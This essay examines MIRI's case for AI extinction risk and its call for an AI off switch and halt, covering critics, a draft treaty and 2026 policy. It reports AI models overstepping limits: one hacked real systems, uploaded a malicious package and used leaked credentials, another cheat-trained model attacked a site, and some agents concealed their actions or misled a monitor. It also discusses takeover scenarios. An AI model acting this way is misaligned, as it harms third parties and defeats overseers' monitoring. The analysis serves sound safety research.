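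The comparative advantage calculation assumes that Sylvania goes on existing, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia would gain more by seizing Sylvania's land. After people invented the car, they stopped "trading" with horses and sent many of them to glue factories, because a horse's work was no longer worth the hay it ate. A superintelligence could likewise use the resources needed to keep people alive to run more copies of itself. Comparative advantage therefore gives people little protection once machines can replace their labour and take their land.

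A commenter on the essay objected that there would be billions of AIs of many designs working in competing firms, not a single superintelligence. Markets, the commenter argued, can make selfish agents serve others, as when a baker sells bread to earn a living. One reply was that the AIs might be copies of only a few models. Copies with the same goal would have no reason to compete, so they could act together against people. Another reply was that very intelligent firms could dispossess people without breaking any rules, through manipulative advertising, small print in contracts and lobbying to change the law. Capitalism has served people well partly because employers needed their labour. Competition might keep any one AI from taking over, but it wouldn't by itself give any AI a reason to look after people.

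The more damaging objection to the word "extinction" is that an AI might take control and still keep some people alive. Transformer's *Book Review* complained that Yudkowsky and Soares can't explain why humans keep monkeys around. In the comments on the essay, Greenblatt estimated that people spend more than a billionth of their resources on monkeys, or over $100,000 a year. He thought there was about a 40% chance that AIs that took over would care about people at least slightly, enough to prevent extinction. With the possibility of deals included, he thought extinction was less likely than not, though many people might still die in the takeover.

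Yudkowsky had calculated that the Earth receives about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light. For a superintelligence that used all the rest, leaving this light alone would mean giving up the same share of its resources as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Yudkowsky's point was that Arnault still won't give a stranger $77 without a reason. But if an AI cared about people as much as Greenblatt thinks people care about monkeys, it would give them a billionth of its resources, about twice the share needed to spare the Earth's sunlight. The comparison is too favorable to the optimists in one respect, since the Earth would make up almost everything an AI had when it first took over, and sparing it then would take far more than a billionth of its resources.

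A commenter on MIRI's side replied that people have taken most of the monkeys' habitat without hesitation, and that there is no good reason to expect AIs to be even that kind. The wolves of 20,000 years ago wouldn't have chosen to become dogs. Greenblatt and Shlegeris agree that such an outcome would be terrible. But if Greenblatt is right, the probability of extinction stays below 50% even if a hostile takeover is certain, so the essay's "upward of 90%" is too high as an estimate of extinction.

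### Claude on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. As with o1, the models' task was to retrieve a secret. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service, registered with the main public repository for Python software and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulation.

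Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. Its researchers then reran the model from various points in the episode and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what it did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its actions were reckless. It found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

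This supports MIRI's claim about tenacity and some of the critic's doubts about what follows from it. Mythos 5 treated other people's property as a means to its task, much as the argument about obstacles predicts. But it stayed within that task for many hours and showed no sign of seeking lasting power. Another Anthropic experiment bears on the missing premise about generalisation. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight production models attacked the site, but a variant that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Bad habits from training can evidently spread to much more serious behaviour, but here they spread from cheating to hacking, which is much narrower than a general drive for power.

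Developers do seem able to reduce the problem, as MacAskill would expect. In 150 runs of a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. But the newer models did harm only when they had written that the situation was fake, which it was. The results therefore can't show what the models would do if they were convinced that the stakes were real. Testers would face the same difficulty with a superintelligence, since they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over.

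The incidents also exposed weaknesses in oversight. Anthropic's audits before release hadn't warned of misalignment this severe. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 misled the monitor, but as far as Anthropic could tell, it wasn't trying to hide anything. OpenAI's agents, however, often did try to hide what they had done in the July attack. The lack of concealment in Anthropic's four cases is therefore weak evidence about other models, and even weaker evidence about a system intelligent enough to conceal its actions well.

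## What halt does the essay call for, and could it work?

MIRI asks governments to build an off switch for advanced AI work, and calls this the top immediate priority. Governments would have to identify everyone doing the work, track the hardware, and confine the work to a limited number of monitored and secured sites. They would also need plans and a chain of command for a shutdown. In addition, MIRI asks for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves.

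MIRI hopes the off switch will win broader support than a ban because it would also help in lesser emergencies, for instance if AIs got stuck in loops with one another and generated enough traffic to slow the internet. MIRI expects that without prior arrangements, officials would respond late, argue over jurisdiction and get held up in court. But an off switch can prevent extinction only if it reaches far enough and somebody uses it in time.

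### Why MIRI rejects milder plans

A less demanding plan is for the United States and a few close allies to regulate their own companies and stay ahead of everyone else. MIRI thinks this would fail because whoever builds a superintelligence won't control it. It compares the technology to "a sort of global suicide bomb" that would kill its developer along with everyone else, whether a democracy or a dictatorship built it first. This objection depends entirely on the argument about wrong goals. If a careful developer had a good chance of aligning a superintelligence, it would matter a great deal who built it first.

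MIRI also rejects waiting for clearer evidence, since nobody can predict the point of no return. Even clear evidence might not produce the political will to stop, and shutting AI down will cost more as the economy comes to depend on it.

The third alternative is a well-funded crash programme to solve alignment. Its organiser would have to find the few people able to recognise a fatal flaw among many with strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas. Those experts would then need the authority to reject every proposal, if necessary. MIRI thinks there are too few such experts and that the work could easily take several generations of researchers.

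This argument also creates a problem for MIRI's own plan. If governments can't tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, they will also struggle to tell when it is safe to end a halt. A halt would give them time to train more people to judge proposals, but those people could still agree on the wrong answer.

### Four trajectories

MIRI's governance researchers have worked out the policy in much more detail. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI. In a US National Project, the American government would race to build it and then establish control over AI development everywhere. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies competing under little regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries would keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt any rival's project. The researchers'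 favoured option is an off switch that leads to a halt. They rated the risks as follows:

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the top row seems to describe a halt that governments have already established. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of establishing one as a drawback, but the risk ratings don't include it. A government that tried for a halt and failed would face the risks in one of the other rows.

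Sabotage would require security at the main AI projects to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what was going on and interfere.

### The draft agreement

A later proposal from the same team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the text of a treaty. It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that other states would join, some for security and access to AI infrastructure, others under threat of sanctions. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

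The agreement would regulate training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, they use. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict even by 2025 standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

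Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does about 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at half its capacity, an unmonitored cluster of the maximum size manages about 8 × 10¹⁵ per second:

Time to reach 10²² FLOP ≈ 10²² / (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 million seconds ≈ 2 weeks

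Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP ≈ 10²⁴ / (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 125 million seconds ≈ 4 years

Someone cheating with one small cluster could therefore exceed the lower threshold quickly but would need years to exceed the upper one. To find larger clusters, governments would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips, because tamper-resistant monitoring devices aren't ready.

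The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. After ten years, a result that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which one H100 could perform in under ten hours. If that continued, a halt lasting decades would require governments to police ordinary computers. The team dislikes restricting research but sees no other way to keep the limits on chips effective.

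Countries could punish open violations with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then with "other means at their disposal", a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or military force. The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed on methods for superintelligence, and once a cautious, globally monitored project existed to build it. But by MIRI's own reasoning about the first critical try, researchers couldn't be sure from success on weaker systems that those methods would work on a superintelligence.

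The team thought its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that it might later fall short. The plan was to stop before any AI could automate AI research, since governments would otherwise have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Given what METR found at Anthropic, a treaty signed now would probably need these more invasive controls. The research ban has also become harder to verify. The plan involved monitoring the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills, and AI research assistants could enlarge that group considerably.

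### Would a long halt do more harm than good?

In *Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, McCluskey agrees that the off switch is the most urgent policy task, but he doubts that a long halt is wise. It would be expensive, and the technology industry would fight it much harder than his own proposals. Development might move to a black market that ignored safety, and when legal work resumed, it might be faster and less careful than if it had never stopped. He would prepare to slow or halt some AI development for several years, ideally restricting AIs that act independently and exempting tool-like ones.

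McCluskey also expects a halt to become easier as AI approaches human ability. He thinks at least half the difficulty is that voters and politicians believe AI progress is mostly hype. He is about 85% confident that an AI will be able to convince most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons before any AI can conquer the world. An AI as capable as Elon Musk might warn against building a smarter one, even if it didn't care about people, because the smarter AI might not share its goals. McCluskey would require companies to ask their best AIs regularly how risky the next one would be. This would cost almost nothing, but a misaligned AI might have reasons to lie.

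The draft treaty's black-market problem looks manageable at first, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. It would get worse if algorithms kept improving. Waiting would also make a halt harder to enforce, since more chips would be in circulation and governments might have built secret facilities by then. McCluskey's approach therefore works best if governments build the off switch early and decide later whether to use it, as he recommends.

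Other critics fear that a halt would never end. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, thinks an indefinite pause is somewhat plausible and would probably do more harm than good. He acknowledges that some moratoriums end quickly, such as the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but others become permanent bans in law. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of an extremely long halt low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that would benefit them so much. But even if people remember those benefits, a government that gained new powers from the halt might want to keep it going.

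A central objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) is that the machinery needed to enforce a global pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. The treaty's drafters concede that governments could abuse its monitoring powers, but reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it, but MIRI's main argument is that nobody could.

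Belrose also argued that alignment research stagnates without more capable systems to study, as it did before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. This objection has weakened with time, because the draft agreement would let researchers keep today's models, which are far more capable than GPT-3 and misbehave in ways that nobody fully understands. Researchers could do years of useful work on these models, though they couldn't observe problems that appear only in stronger systems.

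MacAskill criticized the book for relying almost entirely on one strategy. He would rather push many measures that each help a little, including ways of slowing the period when AIs rapidly improve AI. He thinks a worldwide ban is extremely unlikely, and that if only the leaders stopped, laggards would catch up and there would be more competitors if the race resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He also recalled trying to persuade a donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it.

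One reply to MacAskill was that small measures don't add up to decades of delay, and that proposing a plan that would work could be one of his many measures. His complaint applies less to the essay than to the book's public campaign, because the essay puts the off switch first. MacAskill supports government monitoring of computing power, which is a large part of the off switch.

### Should anyone stop alone?

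In late 2026, supporters of a global pause disagreed about what to do if it didn't happen. The blogger Scott Alexander coined "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for the view that companies and countries should stop building superintelligence even if their rivals continue, and that concerned employees should quit. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander considers a global pause, his Plan A, the best outcome but an unlikely one. He therefore thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, in which there is no global pause and the companies most concerned about alignment stay ahead. In his view, Plan C would be less likely to succeed if those companies stopped or lost their most careful staff.

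Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for the failure of Plan A, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks resignations raise awareness effectively, more capable models shorten the time left, and a moderate form of SURA would probably help even Plan C. He also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that Plan C amounts to an openly nationalistic race, since every competitor can believe it should win. Alexander replied that he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one nuclear power to disarm alone. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, answered with a Mexican militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy. The government would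 have good reason to arrest both groups. Alexander's analogies fit if the careful company mainly protects people from the others, and Pace's fits if it adds to the danger. The analogies can't settle which is true, because that depends largely on how likely the careful company is to succeed at alignment.

MIRI's essay says that cautious projects may halt voluntarily, but that this "does nothing" to prevent incautious ones from going ahead. Stopping alone would therefore help only if it influenced others. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a less risky way to seek that influence, in which a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. This answers much of Alexander's objection, but Irving acknowledges that the company must decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause is working.

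### How much of an off switch exists?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and announced a training delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In a passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

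The delay falls far short of MIRI's halt. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. It names MIRI's draft as one candidate. Amodei does want legislation, and the principles listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) include outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

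OpenAI came closer to testing an off switch. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. MIRI wants this kind of machinery, but OpenAI decides when to use it.

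Governments have done less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditors might notice a dangerous project, but the accord doesn't commit anyone to stopping it. In November President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Four days later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). So far that is only a request, and its aim is to manage the risks of AI, which is much weaker than a ban.

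The first part of MIRI's list is the nearest to complete, because most of the leading companies are well known, though secret government projects would be harder to identify. Chip production is concentrated enough to make tracking feasible, but no international body yet tracks where the chips are or what they are used for. Outside evaluators work inside some companies on terms the companies have accepted, but this falls far short of confining advanced AI to inspected sites. The chain of command exists only within individual companies. No measure taken in 2026 enables a government, or a group of governments, to order a worldwide shutdown and verify it.
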